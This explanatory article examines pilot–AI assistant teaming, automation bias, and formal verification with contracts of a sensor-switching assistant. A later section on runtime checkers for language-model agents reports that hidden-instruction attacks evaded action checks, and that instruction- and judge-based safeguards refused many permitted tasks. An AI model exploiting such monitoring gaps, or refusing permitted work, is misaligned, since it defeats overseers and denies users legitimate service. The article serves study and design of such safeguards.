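An airline might not notice, because other measures would improve. The pilot's own error rate falls from 10% to 7%, since the assistant is right more often than the pilot. Disagreements fall from 140 to 56. A manager who saw these changes could reasonably conclude that the team was working well.

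The 60% is an assumption, but it isn't unreasonably high. For the share of pilots making the Hanover error to rise from one in eight to six in eight, about 70% would have to accept the advice unchecked. That estimate comes from tiny groups and a scenario designed to mislead, so we can infer little from it about ordinary flights.

The pilot and the assistant can also make the same error even when the pilot checks carefully. If the pilot compares the Lidar position with the same faulty map that the assistant uses, the check will confirm the mistake. Checking against a landmark outside avoids this.

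### Do the usual remedies work?

Explaining the advice is a common remedy, with mixed results. In their review of earlier research, Zhang and colleagues report that explanations often increase trust in wrong advice, even among experts, although one research group found that they can reduce it under certain conditions. Most of this research tested lay people on simple tasks. Users also have to understand the explanation. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) report that when controllers tried an assistant that orders aircraft for a runway, some found levels of its explanations unclear and some missed the arrows marking a change of order.

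Pilots may mainly want an explanation of what the assistant considered. In the diversion study, 17 of the 32 asked what the tool took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only four asked how it weighted its criteria. A list of what the assistant has and has not checked would answer the more common question, but six of eight pilots still chose Hanover after the researchers warned them that the tool ignored anything outside its table.

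Showing pilots the computer's confidence has better support. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with a decision aid for in-flight icing in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Fifteen instructor pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while another 15 saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and more often reversed a response that was not working. This remedy depends on the confidence being justified. An assistant that judges sensors by whether they agree could report its highest confidence when two of them share an error.

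If pilots checked the advice only when they felt unsure, they would miss many of the cases that need checking. *Question of experience* describes a study of simulated icing decisions in which 40% of pilots who made good decisions felt very comfortable with them, as did 36% of those who flew into severe icing.

Training pilots about automation bias has had limited success. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, training reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed but not the number of events they missed. In a 2001 study of professional crews, neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any measurable effect.

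Another approach is to withhold the recommendation until the person has made a first decision. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduces overreliance in other fields, but that users dislike it and get no help while making that decision. Several pilots in their study proposed it anyway. One compared it to a captain who avoids naming a preferred airport first, because the first officer would probably just agree.

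The route-planning experiment offers some evidence from pilots. The sketchers, who had to form a plan before the computer evaluated it, considered the uncertainty in the forecast more often, but some of their routes were inefficient. Giving hints during normal flight is a gentler way to get pilots thinking early, and it lets them use the assistant's help as they think. But pilots in the diversion study had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, so their plans were of little use when Hamburg closed and there was no hurry.

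For the sensor warning, this evidence supports keeping the three positions on display throughout the descent. Jalaeian and colleagues likewise prefer permanent displays to ones that pop up when a situation is complex and uncertain. If GPS drifts early, the assistant could hold back its recommendation until the pilot has compared the positions with a landmark. If it drifts later, there may be time only for a command, and the icing figures show how reliable the assistant would have to be for a command to do more good than harm.

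## Writing the division as contracts and testing the assistant against them

An assistant should test the Lidar before recommending it. The program that Bhattacharyya and colleagues built omitted that test, even though they had proved that a pilot and an assistant who met the written requirements would work together as the designers intended. Their case study shows how engineers can describe a division of work precisely enough for software to analyse, and that such an analysis can miss omissions like this one.

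### From crew habits to a model

The researchers, most of them from the avionics company Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology, worked out the assistant's duties in repeated discussions with an expert on human-machine teams. They turned crew resource management's habit of waiting for an acknowledgement into a requirement that the interface show the pilot what the assistant has found and let the pilot answer.

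The engineers then modelled the whole team in AADL, a standard language for describing the parts of an embedded computer system and the connections between them. The model has components for the pilot, the assistant, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. Weight on the wheels shows that the aircraft has landed and can no longer abandon the landing. The assistant tells the pilot whether each sensor is reliable, and the pilot replies "agree" or "disagree".

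The researchers put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can build a pilot to a specification. These requirements record what the designers expect a pilot to do. Engineers can test these expectations with people in a simulator, and sometimes the interface can enforce them. For example, if the designers expect a pilot to abandon a landing only during the landing phase, the display can grey out that option at other times.

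### How contracts combine

A *contract* states what a component guarantees, provided that its assumptions about its surroundings hold. *Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two components. The first guarantees an output below 18 if its input is below 10, and the second guarantees an output below 38 if its input is below 20. If the first component's output is the second's input, an engineer can conclude that an input below 10 leads to a final output below 38, because any number below 18 is also below 20. The engineer doesn't need to look inside either component.

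In symbols, with A for an assumption, G for a guarantee and an arrow for "if … then":

A₁ → G₁, G₁ → A₂ and A₂ → G₂ together give A₁ → G₂

Without the middle link between the two contracts, each component could meet its own contract and the pair could still fail. For example, if the first component guaranteed only an output below 25, it could pass on a 22, and the second component's guarantee would no longer apply. The unmonitored cabin pressure was the same kind of gap, because the pilot and the assistant each relied on a guarantee that the other had never given.

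The case study used AGREE, an extension of AADL that checks these links automatically. It also checks whether the components' guarantees together imply the requirements on the whole system, so engineers can analyse a large system in layers rather than all at once. A further check is for conflicts among the requirements on a single component. For example, a pilot could not answer every warning within one second if they first had to find a landmark and that took three seconds.

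### The rules for changing sensors

The sensor-agreement rule compares positions in pairs. Write *h* for a sensor's horizontal position, *v* for its vertical position and *a* for the aircraft's height above the ground. Sensor *i* is reliable if, for at least one other sensor *j*,

|hᵢ − hⱼ| ≤ H(a) and |vᵢ − vⱼ| ≤ V(a)

where H(a) and V(a) are the largest differences allowed at that height. The rule does not require all the reliable sensors to agree with one another. With a limit of 30 metres, sensors at 0, 25 and 50 metres along a street would all count as reliable, because the middle one is close enough to both of the others.

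The model advances in steps. Under the pilot's contract, the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor exactly when the assistant reported it unreliable one step earlier. The assistant's contract then determines which sensor the aircraft uses:

- If the assistant had no sensor to recommend, the aircraft keeps the one in use.
- If the assistant had recommended a sensor and the pilot agrees that the one in use is unreliable, the aircraft changes to the recommended sensor.
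- Otherwise, the aircraft keeps the one in use.

In the design, the assistant tests the replacement when choosing what to recommend, before this switching rule applies. It may recommend only a reliable sensor, and if there is none it recommends nothing. The switching rule itself does not test the replacement.

### Nine properties of the team

The contracts describe the pilot and the assistant separately. To find out how the two would behave together, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote nine *team properties* and proved them from the contracts with AGREE. The right-hand column shows which part of the design makes each property true.

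| Team property | What it follows from |
|---|---|
| 1. The pilot answers the assistant's warnings about unreliable sensors | Pilot's contract |
| 2–4. Neither GPS, nor Lidar, nor the inertial unit can be the only reliable sensor | Agreement rule |
| 5. The assistant recommends the sensor in use unless it becomes unreliable | Rule for recommending |
| 6. If the pilot agrees with a warning and the assistant has recommended another sensor, that sensor takes over | Switching rule |
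| 7. If the pilot disagrees, the sensor in use stays the same | Switching rule |
| 8. An unreliable sensor is in use only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no sensor was reliable one step earlier | Both contracts |
| 9. The sensor in use is always one of those on board | Rules for recommending and switching |

Properties 2 to 4 hold because agreement between sensors is mutual. If GPS is close enough to Lidar to count as reliable, then Lidar also counts as reliable. The number of reliable sensors can therefore be zero, two or three, but never one.

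Property 8 limits the use of an unreliable sensor, and its proof needs both contracts. Suppose GPS is in use and unreliable, and none of the three exceptions applies. Then GPS was already unreliable one step ago, so the pilot has to answer now, and since the pilot did not disagree, the answer is "agree". Some other sensor was reliable one step ago, so the assistant had one to recommend. If GPS was in use then, the switching rule has now replaced it. If another sensor was in use, the assistant can't have switched to GPS, because it recommends only reliable sensors. Either way, GPS is not in use now, which contradicts the assumption.

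An engineer doesn't have to write out this argument, because AGREE passes the contracts to a *model checker*, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for one that violates a stated property. If the checker finds one, it returns a *counterexample*, a list of what happened at each step. It can prove that no violation exists by showing that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it. For property 9, the aircraft starts with one of its three sensors, and each step either keeps the current sensor or changes to another of the three, so the property holds for a flight of any length.

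The exceptions in property 8 allow the aircraft to switch to a faulty Lidar if the Lidar has only just become unreliable. This could happen if the Lidar is reliable when the assistant recommends it but fails before the pilot answers. The property allows this for one step, but doesn't define how many seconds a step lasts.

### An assistant made of rules

AGREE proved these properties of the design without examining any program. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the team will have the nine properties if the assistant meets its requirements and the pilot behaves as modeled. They still had to show that their assistant met its requirements.

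The assistant was written in Soar, a framework for programs that reason with if–then rules. Each rule lists conditions and an action to propose when they hold. The program finds the rules that apply, selects one of the proposed actions, carries it out and starts again. One rule proposes the take-off action if the aircraft is taking off, its flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. Others detect sensor errors, respond to an unreliable sensor, or handle landings and aborted landings.

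A model checker cannot read Soar, so the researchers wrote a translator that turns the rules into a model for a checker called nuXmv. The translator expands Soar's abbreviations, lists every variable and works out what kind of values each can take. It turns each rule's conditions into conditions for a change of state in the model. The model alternates between selecting a rule and applying it, as Soar does. Automatic translation makes it more likely that the engineers are analysing the program they will use, although a translator can introduce errors.

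The researchers also added facts about flight to the model, using an input template based on their simulated AW609 that included how altitude responds to the throttle. Without it, nuXmv returned a counterexample in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, which did not reveal a fault in the assistant. In another counterexample, the sensors went wrong and recovered before the assistant had diagnosed the error. This is more plausible on a real flight, where GPS reception could improve briefly as the aircraft passed a gap between buildings. A template that excludes such behaviour removes a distracting counterexample, but the resulting proof does not cover that behaviour.

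The researchers ran 24 queries on the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 on the abandoned landing. The longest executions took 67 and 140 steps respectively. Some queries asked whether the program could reach a certain condition, and others whether a limit always held, such as a throttle setting of no more than 1.0. A third kind had the form

G(p → F q)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". In one example, p is a GPS error over the limit and q is the assistant marking a sensor unreliable. Whenever the error occurs, the marking has to follow.

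Another of the printed forms, F(X p → q), where X means "at the next step", is much weaker. The if–then statement needs to hold at only one moment, and it is true whenever its condition is false. A run therefore passes if p is false at any step after the first, regardless of q. This makes the number of successful queries a poor measure of how thoroughly the researchers tested the assistant.

### What the analysis found

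Bhattacharyya and colleagues report nine errors, which they found through a mixture of formal verification and simulation.

| Finding | Location of the error |
|---|---|
| 1. The assistant did not respond to the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because a supporting program handled the answer | Assistant |
| 2. The rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and the throttle exceeded its maximum | Assistant |
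| 3. The assistant missed the pilot's selection after an abandoned landing | Assistant |
| 4. The translator included a Soar variable that it should have left out | Translator |
| 5. The assistant did not reset the command to abandon a landing after dealing with it | Assistant |
| 6. The translator declared some variables as whole numbers although the program used fractions | Translator |
| 7. Parentheses were in the wrong place in the rule for selecting the recommended sensor | Assistant's requirements |
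| 8. The pilot selected a landing option one step too late | Pilot's "requirements" |
| 9. The assistant did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it | Assistant |

Only five of the nine errors were in the assistant. The other four were in the translator or the requirements, so a team that trusted its specification and tools would have missed them. In findings 1 and 3, the assistant could fail to respond when the pilot gave a proper answer.

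The throttle error is the kind that model checkers are good at finding. A tester would probably try a low setting and a high one, and both would work, but a model checker covers every value the model allows, including exactly 0.9.

### The replacement that nobody checked

The missing check in finding 9 is harder to expose. Suppose an aircraft is using GPS above a straight street. Its three sensors each give its position in metres along the street, they agree on height, and the permitted difference is 30 metres. Suppose also that the faulty program always recommends Lidar when GPS fails.

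| GPS | Lidar | Inertial unit | Reliable sensors | What the contract allows | What the program recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 10 m | 0 m | Lidar and inertial unit | A change to either | Lidar |
| 400 m | 900 m | 0 m | None | No change | Lidar |

The program gives acceptable advice for the readings in the first row, but without checking anything. In the second row, the nearest two positions are 400 metres apart, so no sensor is reliable. The contract requires the assistant to recommend nothing, and GPS stays in use with a warning. The program recommends Lidar instead. If the pilot agrees, the aircraft's estimated position jumps 500 metres, with no evidence that the new position is more accurate.

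The agreement rule makes this fault easy to miss. If GPS disagrees with both other sensors, those two are either both reliable or both unreliable, so the missing check makes a difference only when all three disagree. In the scenario that Bhattacharyya and colleagues simulated, GPS failed while Lidar and the inertial unit still agreed. A program without the check would behave the same as one with it, however many times engineers repeated the simulation.

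The team properties would not catch it either. Suppose the pilot agrees and the aircraft changes to the unreliable Lidar. Property 8 normally forbids this, but it makes an exception when no sensor was reliable one step earlier. The team still satisfies all nine properties even though the program has broken the assistant's contract, so engineers have to compare the program with the contract itself.

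When Bhattacharyya and colleagues made that comparison, they could not copy the requirement into nuXmv because they had designed the program and the AADL model in parallel, and the program had no variable for a recommended sensor. The closest query they could write checked whether the assistant kept its sensor until that sensor was faulty and the pilot had agreed to a change. The program passed. It would also pass in the second row of the table, because GPS is faulty, the pilot has agreed, and the query does not cover the Lidar.

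The researchers report that they found the omission while matching the AADL requirements to the nuXmv model. The formal requirement stated that the replacement must be reliable, and they could see that nothing in the program corresponded to it. Writing the requirement precisely was therefore useful, even though the query derived from it was too weak. They recommend building future assistants from the verified model and keeping the two consistent. They also want an algorithm to do the matching, so that it does not depend on somebody noticing a difference.

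The missing check was also a gap if the pilot had no duty to verify the replacement, because then neither party was checking the Lidar. The pilot requirement that Bhattacharyya and colleagues print is only to answer the warning, but they print a selection of the requirements, so the complete model may have included a duty to verify. In the design, the assistant would at least report all three sensors as unreliable. An alert pilot might then ask why it was recommending one of them, although the requirement to answer a warning about GPS does not oblige the pilot to ask.

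### When two sensors share an error

Adding the missing check would not make every recommendation safe. Suppose GPS reads 400 metres, Lidar 410 and the inertial unit 0, and the aircraft is really at 0. This could happen if the Lidar software used the GPS position to choose which part of a city map to search, and matched its measurements to a similar-looking block there.

GPS and Lidar are only 10 metres apart, so both count as reliable under the rule, and the inertial unit, the only sensor that is right, is rejected. If the aircraft is using the inertial unit, the assistant warns the pilot about it and recommends one of the others. A pilot who agrees gets a position about 400 metres wrong. The assistant has followed the agreement rule and the switching rule, the pilot has answered, and all nine team properties hold. If the aircraft was already using GPS, the assistant gives no warning about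 GPS.

Here the program is correct but the requirement is inadequate. The contracts define "reliable" as "close to another sensor", and the proof covers only that definition. To conclude that a reliable sensor is accurate, an engineer needs a further assumption, such as that two sensors never make the same error at once. Stating the assumption explicitly lets someone ask whether it is true of this Lidar and this GPS receiver, which a model checker cannot determine from the contracts.

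### A mistake that made false properties pass

The sixth finding shows another way a successful check can mislead. Soar does not require programmers to say whether a variable holds whole numbers or fractions, so the translator had to work this out, and it sometimes got it wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that one incorrect declaration, for the air brake, made properties pass that should have failed.

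The paper does not explain the mechanism, but a contradiction in the model would have this effect. Suppose the translator declares the air-brake setting as a whole number, while a rule sets its next value to 0.5. No value satisfies both, so the model has no possible next step and therefore no complete behaviours. A property such as "the throttle never exceeds 1.0" passes if no behaviour violates it, so in this model both the property and its opposite pass.

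The researchers became suspicious because the checker was proving properties immediately. Engineers can test for this problem by including properties that should fail. If the checker proves that the aircraft never leaves the ground, for example, the model is wrong. Engineers can also have the checker produce an example of a normal flight, with a warning, an answer and a change of sensor, before they trust a proof about all flights.

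The same problem can affect AI systems that write formal models. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes and repairs models in the formal language Event-B, building each model through successively more detailed versions. The paper reports that scores for meeting the requirements are inflated when the agent has not sufficiently validated the steps between versions.

### Assistants that learn

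Bhattacharyya and colleagues could translate their assistant because it consisted of readable rules, which a neural network lacks. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* gives three reasons why neural networks are hard to analyse: they can have millions of parameters, small changes in the surroundings can alter their output, and developers usually train them on examples without written requirements.

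A contract can still limit what the rest of the system needs from a network. The later version of the sensor assistant learns when a particular pilot wants to be warned. Ganeriwala and colleagues divide the size of a sensor error into four ranges. In the normal range the assistant must treat the sensor as reliable, and in the most serious range it must treat it as unreliable. In the two ranges between them, it learns from the pilot's answers whether to warn, becoming more likely to give similar warnings after the pilot accepts one and less likely after the pilot rejects one.

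Davis, the project's leader, reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team proved each requirement again after adding the learned warning threshold. Neogi and colleagues write that the learned preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials with a scripted pilot, but that different starting values could produce different final thresholds. They call deciding when to stop training "more an art than a science".

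These results are compatible because the architecture model leaves out the learning algorithm. Its contracts specify what happens for the least and most serious errors, but not for those in between. An assistant that had learned never to warn about middling errors would satisfy the contracts, as would one that always warned about them. A pilot who kept dismissing such warnings during busy descents could train the assistant to stop giving them without violating any contract. So the proof shows that a learned preference can't suppress the most serious warnings, but not that the preference is a good one.

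Designers can also arrange a system so that, under certain conditions, a neural network's errors do not matter. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a car's emergency braking system with three sensors that measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if that vehicle is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three values.

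Suppose the radar and laser readings are both within one metre of the true distance. If the camera's value is higher or lower than both, the median is one of those two readings. If it falls between them, it must also be within a metre. The median is therefore within a metre of the true distance whatever the network does, and the engineers can prove this without analysing the network.

At least one guarantee no longer holds in rain or behind a narrow vehicle. Vin and colleagues use simulation for these conditions, which gives a probability of meeting the contract instead of a proof. Because they tested only the conditions that the proof doesn't cover, they obtained stronger guarantees than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. If developers retrain the network, they need to repeat only the part of the analysis that depends on it.

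The same method could give the aircraft a position, but it needs a similar assumption. If the sensors read 400, 410 and 0 metres and the true position is 0, the median is 400. Only one sensor is accurate, so the proof, which requires two accurate sensors, does not apply. Engineers would need evidence about how often GPS and Lidar fail together among tall buildings, and a contract would show them where to use it.

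*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes extending this reasoning along the whole chain from perception to control. A perception network would come with a bound on its error, and a planner would guarantee safe behaviour for any error within that bound. The two bounds again need to be checked against each other, because a planner's guarantee that assumes an error below 10 metres does not hold if the network guarantees only an error below 30 metres.

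### Checking a language model as it acts

An assistant built on a language model can produce far more responses than anyone could analyse in advance, but engineers can check each action before it takes effect. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) place a checker between a language model and its tools, the outside programs through which it acts. In their example, the contract for an agent that handles refunds requires approval before any refund and sets a limit of $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, the checker blocks the action and sends the agent the reason.

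The checker does not use a language model, so the same sequence of actions always gets the same verdict. It also distinguishes a broken guarantee from a failed assumption. If a contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the service doesn't, the checker reports a problem with the service rather than the agent.

The researchers tested the method on written operating procedures from seven customer-service settings, including banks and hotels, with 40 tasks in each. Some tasks were permitted and others were forbidden.

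| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Another language model judging each action | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The alternatives achieved similar safety mainly by refusing too much. With a weaker language model, the rate of correct blocking fell to 45% with written instructions but stayed at 98% with contracts, because the checker applies the same rules whichever model proposes the action.

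For the sensor assistant, a contract could block any recommendation to switch to a sensor that fails the agreement rule. With readings of 400, 900 and 0 metres, it would have stopped the mistaken recommendation even though the program lacked the check. It would not block the recommendation at 400, 410 and 0, because the recommended sensor passes the rule. The designers would also have to decide what happens after a block, since a pilot low over a city would still need usable advice. In the healthcare tasks, the language model could try again after the checker rejected an action, but it sometimes didn't, and completion fell from 90% to 83%.

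Checking actions also leaves much of a conversation unchecked. The researchers replayed recorded attacks that used hidden instructions to try to mislead an agent, and 82% of the attacks that the checker missed involved no harmful action through a tool. Some consisted only of the agent's reply. The checker can search a reply for particular words or patterns, but it cannot judge whether an ordinary sentence is true. If an assistant tells the pilot that "the Lidar looks fine", and the pilot then changes sensors by hand, the checker may have no action to block.

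### AI tools that write and repair contracts

Writing contracts takes specialised skill, and interpreting a counterexample can take longer than producing it. Language models can now help with both. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) describe a Collins Aerospace system that turns English requirements into contracts and code. If verification fails, the system passes the error back to a language model, which tries again up to a fixed number of times.

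The language model follows reusable rules taken from contracts that have already passed verification. One rule converts a sentence of the form "if X, then the output shall be Y" into an assumption X and a guarantee Y. Another adds a memory of the previous output when the English says a value should not change.

The engineers tried the system on the controls of an infant incubator, an example from an FAA handbook on writing requirements. It produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of text, tables and figures, and the resulting code passed verification. The task took 25 minutes. Without the rules, a language model worked for more than 33 minutes and finished none of the contract tasks.

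The incubator was both the system's first model example and the benchmark, so the test does not show how well the rules transfer to an unfamiliar design. In the demonstration videos, the language model used with the rules is also a newer version than the one used without them, which may account for some of the improvement. More fundamentally, verification compares the code with the contracts, so if the language model misreads an English requirement and writes both from that misreading, the code can still pass. Xiao and colleagues address this by translating each formal rule back into English for a person to review.

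AGREE-Dog, a tool that Tahat and colleagues presented in 2025, helps engineers when a contract fails. It gives a language model the design, the written requirements and AGREE's counterexample. The model explains the failure in plain language and suggests a repair, which the engineer can apply with one click before AGREE checks the whole design again. The developers inserted faults into a model of an autonomous car and tried 13 scenarios. Every repaired design passed, with very little human input. They say the work took minutes, when it had previously taken days or weeks.

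Counterexamples seem to be important in helping a model correct its answers. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), language models corrected answers that a solver had rejected. Results were 18.5 percentage points better when the models were shown the counterexample than when they were told only which requirement they had violated. A specific failing case lets the model locate its mistake. In the sensor example, "400, 900 and 0, and you recommended Lidar" would be much more useful than "replacement rule violated".

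A repair can also remove the failure by weakening the requirement. Tahat and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several possible repairs, some of which violate the system's requirements, so their tool compares them with requirements defined in advance. An engineer using such a tool on the sensor assistant might find that the contract requires a reliable replacement but the program does not check for one. Adding the check to the program would resolve the mismatch, but so would deleting the requirement from the contract. After the deletion, AGREE would still prove the nine team properties for readings like 400, 900 and 0, so the engineer has to read the changed contract as well as the result.

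## What the proof assumes about the pilot

Engineers can correct an assistant that breaks its contract, but the pilot's contract only states what the pilot is expected to do. The nine team properties depend on the pilot answering each warning one step later, and no model checker can prove that a real pilot will do so. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work, giving the example of a pilot too busy to respond to an alert.

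### A pilot who does not answer

In 2025, Ganeriwala and colleagues examined what happens when the pilot doesn't answer. They used AMASE, a tool that extends AGREE by letting engineers give a component a fault and check which properties still hold. In the fault they gave the pilot, the pilot's answer stays "neutral" after the assistant issues an alert.

Two requirements on the team failed. One is that the pilot answers warnings, which a silent pilot violates by definition. The other is property 8, which allows an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no sensor was reliable one step earlier.

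The counterexample has two steps. Sensors 1 and 2 are GPS and Lidar, as in the original model. Levels 1 and 2 are the two middle ranges of error, and level 2 is the larger.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | GPS | GPS |
| State of GPS | Unreliable, level 1 error | Unreliable, level 2 error |
| GPS one step earlier | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Any reliable sensor one step earlier? | Yes | Yes |
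| Sensor recommended one step earlier | GPS | Lidar |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Property 8 | Holds | Fails |

In the first step, GPS has only just become unreliable, so the property allows it to stay in use. The assistant recommends Lidar, but the pilot doesn't have to respond yet. In the second step, the pilot must respond but doesn't, and GPS stays in use while its error grows. None of the property's three exceptions applies, because GPS was already unreliable, Lidar was available, and the pilot has not disagreed.

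The assistant has followed its switching rule throughout, because the rule lets it change sensors only when the pilot agrees. If the pilot doesn't answer, the assistant doesn't change sensors, just as if the pilot had refused.

The counterexample does not show how often pilots fail to answer, or for how long. A single missed step is enough to violate the property, and a step has no fixed length in seconds, so the same two columns could represent a pilot who is slightly slow or one who has fainted. Davis reports that the team also analysed delayed answers as a fault.

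Waiting had already caused trouble in a copilot program that some of the same researchers built to help a pilot handle an engine failure during take-off. Its 15 rules followed an airliner's procedures, in which one pilot's spoken call often prompts the other's next task. If an engine failed above 80 knots while the aircraft could still stop on the runway, the program followed the procedure for abandoning the take-off.

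This program kept running between events by counting. In simulated flights, an event always occurred before the count grew too large, but model checking showed that the count could go out of range if the wait was long enough. The developers had relied on waits being short without stating that assumption. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that the earlier approach also lacked requirements drawn from research on how people work with machines.

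### Taking over after five seconds

The 2025 version of the sensor assistant no longer waits indefinitely for the pilot to answer. Ganeriwala and colleagues let it change sensors by itself if the pilot has not answered within five seconds, a reliable alternative is available, and the error is "within a safety threshold".

Elsewhere in their paper, that last phrase refers to the most serious range of errors, where the assistant must always warn. If it means the same here, the takeover does not resolve the counterexample, whose errors were at levels 1 and 2. If it means that the error is below the threshold, the takeover covers those errors but not the most serious ones. Either way, some silent pilots would keep using an unreliable GPS.

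The takeover also doesn't make property 8 true as written. During the five seconds, GPS is unreliable, a better sensor is available and the pilot has said nothing, so the property fails until the assistant acts. Engineers would need a property that allows for the wait, such as this one:

The proof assumes that the pilot has disagreed if the sensor in use has been unreliable for more than five seconds and a reliable alternative has been available throughout.

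To prove it, they would have to state how many steps fit into five seconds. They would also have to decide whether a five-second wait is acceptable. At 60 knots an aircraft covers about 150 metres in that time, which is a long way between tall buildings.

The takeover rule replaces the original contract's assumption that the pilot will answer with the assumption that a pilot who objects will say so within five seconds. A pilot who is looking for a landmark so that they can answer properly may take longer, and the assistant will treat the delay as permission. TCAS procedures also allow pilots five seconds to react, but a TCAS advisory is a single command that they have practised obeying. Even so, the radar study found that many responded weakly.

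Neogi and colleagues warn that designers may not be able to rely on a pilot's response if the pilot lacks time, has lost track of the situation or no longer has the skill. The same conditions apply to a pilot's objection. Neogi and colleagues add that crews do not always react to a failure as designers expect, so specialists may need to observe pilots in a simulator.

The takeover also removes the pilot's check on the replacement. Suppose GPS and Lidar share an error and the assistant wrongly rejects the inertial unit. An attentive pilot might notice the mistake from a landmark, but if the pilot is silent, the assistant changes to a wrong position that nobody has checked.

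The software needs a separate rule for late answers. In the 2021 model the pilot answers separately about each sensor, but in the 2025 model the pilot answers about whichever sensor is in use. If the assistant switches from GPS to Lidar just before the pilot's "agree" about GPS arrives, the software could record the pilot as agreeing that Lidar is unreliable, unless it ties each answer to the alert that prompted it.

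Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the takeover in simulated flights without pilot input, and the assistant changed sensors as designed. The flights had no human participants, so they do not show whether five seconds is long enough for a pilot to object.

### Learning when to warn

A pilot can respond to a warning only if the assistant gives one. For errors at levels 1 and 2, the 2025 assistant learns when to warn through *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and increasingly chooses those that earn rewards.

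Neogi and colleagues trained the assistant with a scripted pilot. In each trial, they introduced a random sensor error and the assistant either warned or stayed quiet. The script specified a warning whenever the error value reached 9, where level 2 begins. The assistant scored +1 if its choice matched the script and −1 otherwise. The researchers report that, after about 35 trials, the value of the rule for warning settled at about 1.70 and the value of the rule for staying quiet at about −1.60.

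These values do not by themselves determine what the assistant does. One of the selection methods that the researchers tried, Boltzmann selection, turns them into probabilities. In its standard form, with *w* for the value of warning, *q* for the value of staying quiet and *T* for a setting known as the temperature,

P(warn) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w − q)/T))

A high temperature makes the software try both choices, which helps it learn, while a low one makes it stick to the choice with the higher value. With values of 1.70 and −1.60, the assistant would warn 96% of the time at a temperature of 1 but only 66% at a temperature of 5. Engineers would want to stop this experimentation before anyone relied on the warnings.

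In Ganeriwala and colleagues' table of preferences, the pilot wants warnings about level 1 errors in Lidar but not in the inertial unit. This is hard to reconcile with their example scores for small errors, which favor warning about the inertial unit (0.95) over warning about Lidar (−1.00). The table and the scores may come from different runs, but together they are weak evidence that the assistant learned what this pilot wanted.

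The same table also calls for a warning about a level 1 GPS error but not about a level 2 error. In the counterexample above, the GPS error grew from level 1 to level 2, so an assistant with these preferences would stop warning as the problem got worse. The contracts permit this because they leave both middle levels to the learning. Engineers could rule it out by adding a requirement that if the assistant warns about an error, it must also warn about any larger error in the same sensor.

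### When the assistant learns to stay quiet

The scripted pilot scored every choice, including the choice to stay quiet, but a real pilot can't respond to a warning that was never given. Once the assistant has learned to stay quiet about an error, it gets no more feedback on that error, so a preference formed during a few busy descents could last indefinitely. To correct it, the assistant would have to still give the warning occasionally, or the pilot would have to notice the error unaided and change the setting.

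The pilot's "disagree" also has two effects, keeping the current sensor in use and making similar warnings less likely in future. A pilot might reject a warning because GPS looks accurate, because the error does not matter at this height, or because a controller is talking, but the assistant learns the same thing in each case. The assistant receives a reward when the pilot accepts a warning and a penalty when the pilot rejects one, but the design does not specify what it should learn when the pilot does not respond.

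Pilots who rely on automation to alert them tend to miss problems it does not flag, and here the assistant has learned not to flag errors in the middle ranges. A pilot who has forgotten dismissing GPS warnings last month may assume that the absence of a warning today means the sensors agree. The task of monitoring for these errors has then returned to the pilot, although no one assigned it.

The display partly guards against this. The three position markers stay on the map, and the severity bar shows which errors will trigger a warning (red) and which will not (green). A pilot who studies the bar can see what the assistant has learned. But green usually means all is well, and the pilots in the diversion study found colours hard to ignore even when they knew better. A neutral colour with the words "no warning" would be less likely to mislead.

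If the assistant learns not to warn the pilot, the team can even look better in the formal analysis. When the assistant treats GPS as reliable despite a moderate error, property 8 does not apply, because it limits only the use of *unreliable* sensors. The pilot also has no warning to respond to, so the team passes despite the error.

Neogi and colleagues found that the assistant raised fewer false alarms when it could learn a separate preference for each kind of error and each phase of flight. But it then has fewer of the pilot's answers from which to learn each preference. Three sensors, two levels and four phases of flight would give 24 separate preferences. If each took 35 trials to settle, the assistant would need 840 answers from one pilot, and sensor errors on real flights may be too rare to provide that many.

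Another approach is to finish the learning before the flight. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues describe a pilot program that learned the best path through a checklist offline. Engineers formally verified the new rules before the program used them. If the same method were applied to alerts, a pilot and an engineer could review the learned thresholds together, but the assistant would adapt more slowly.

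### When the pilot misunderstands the automation

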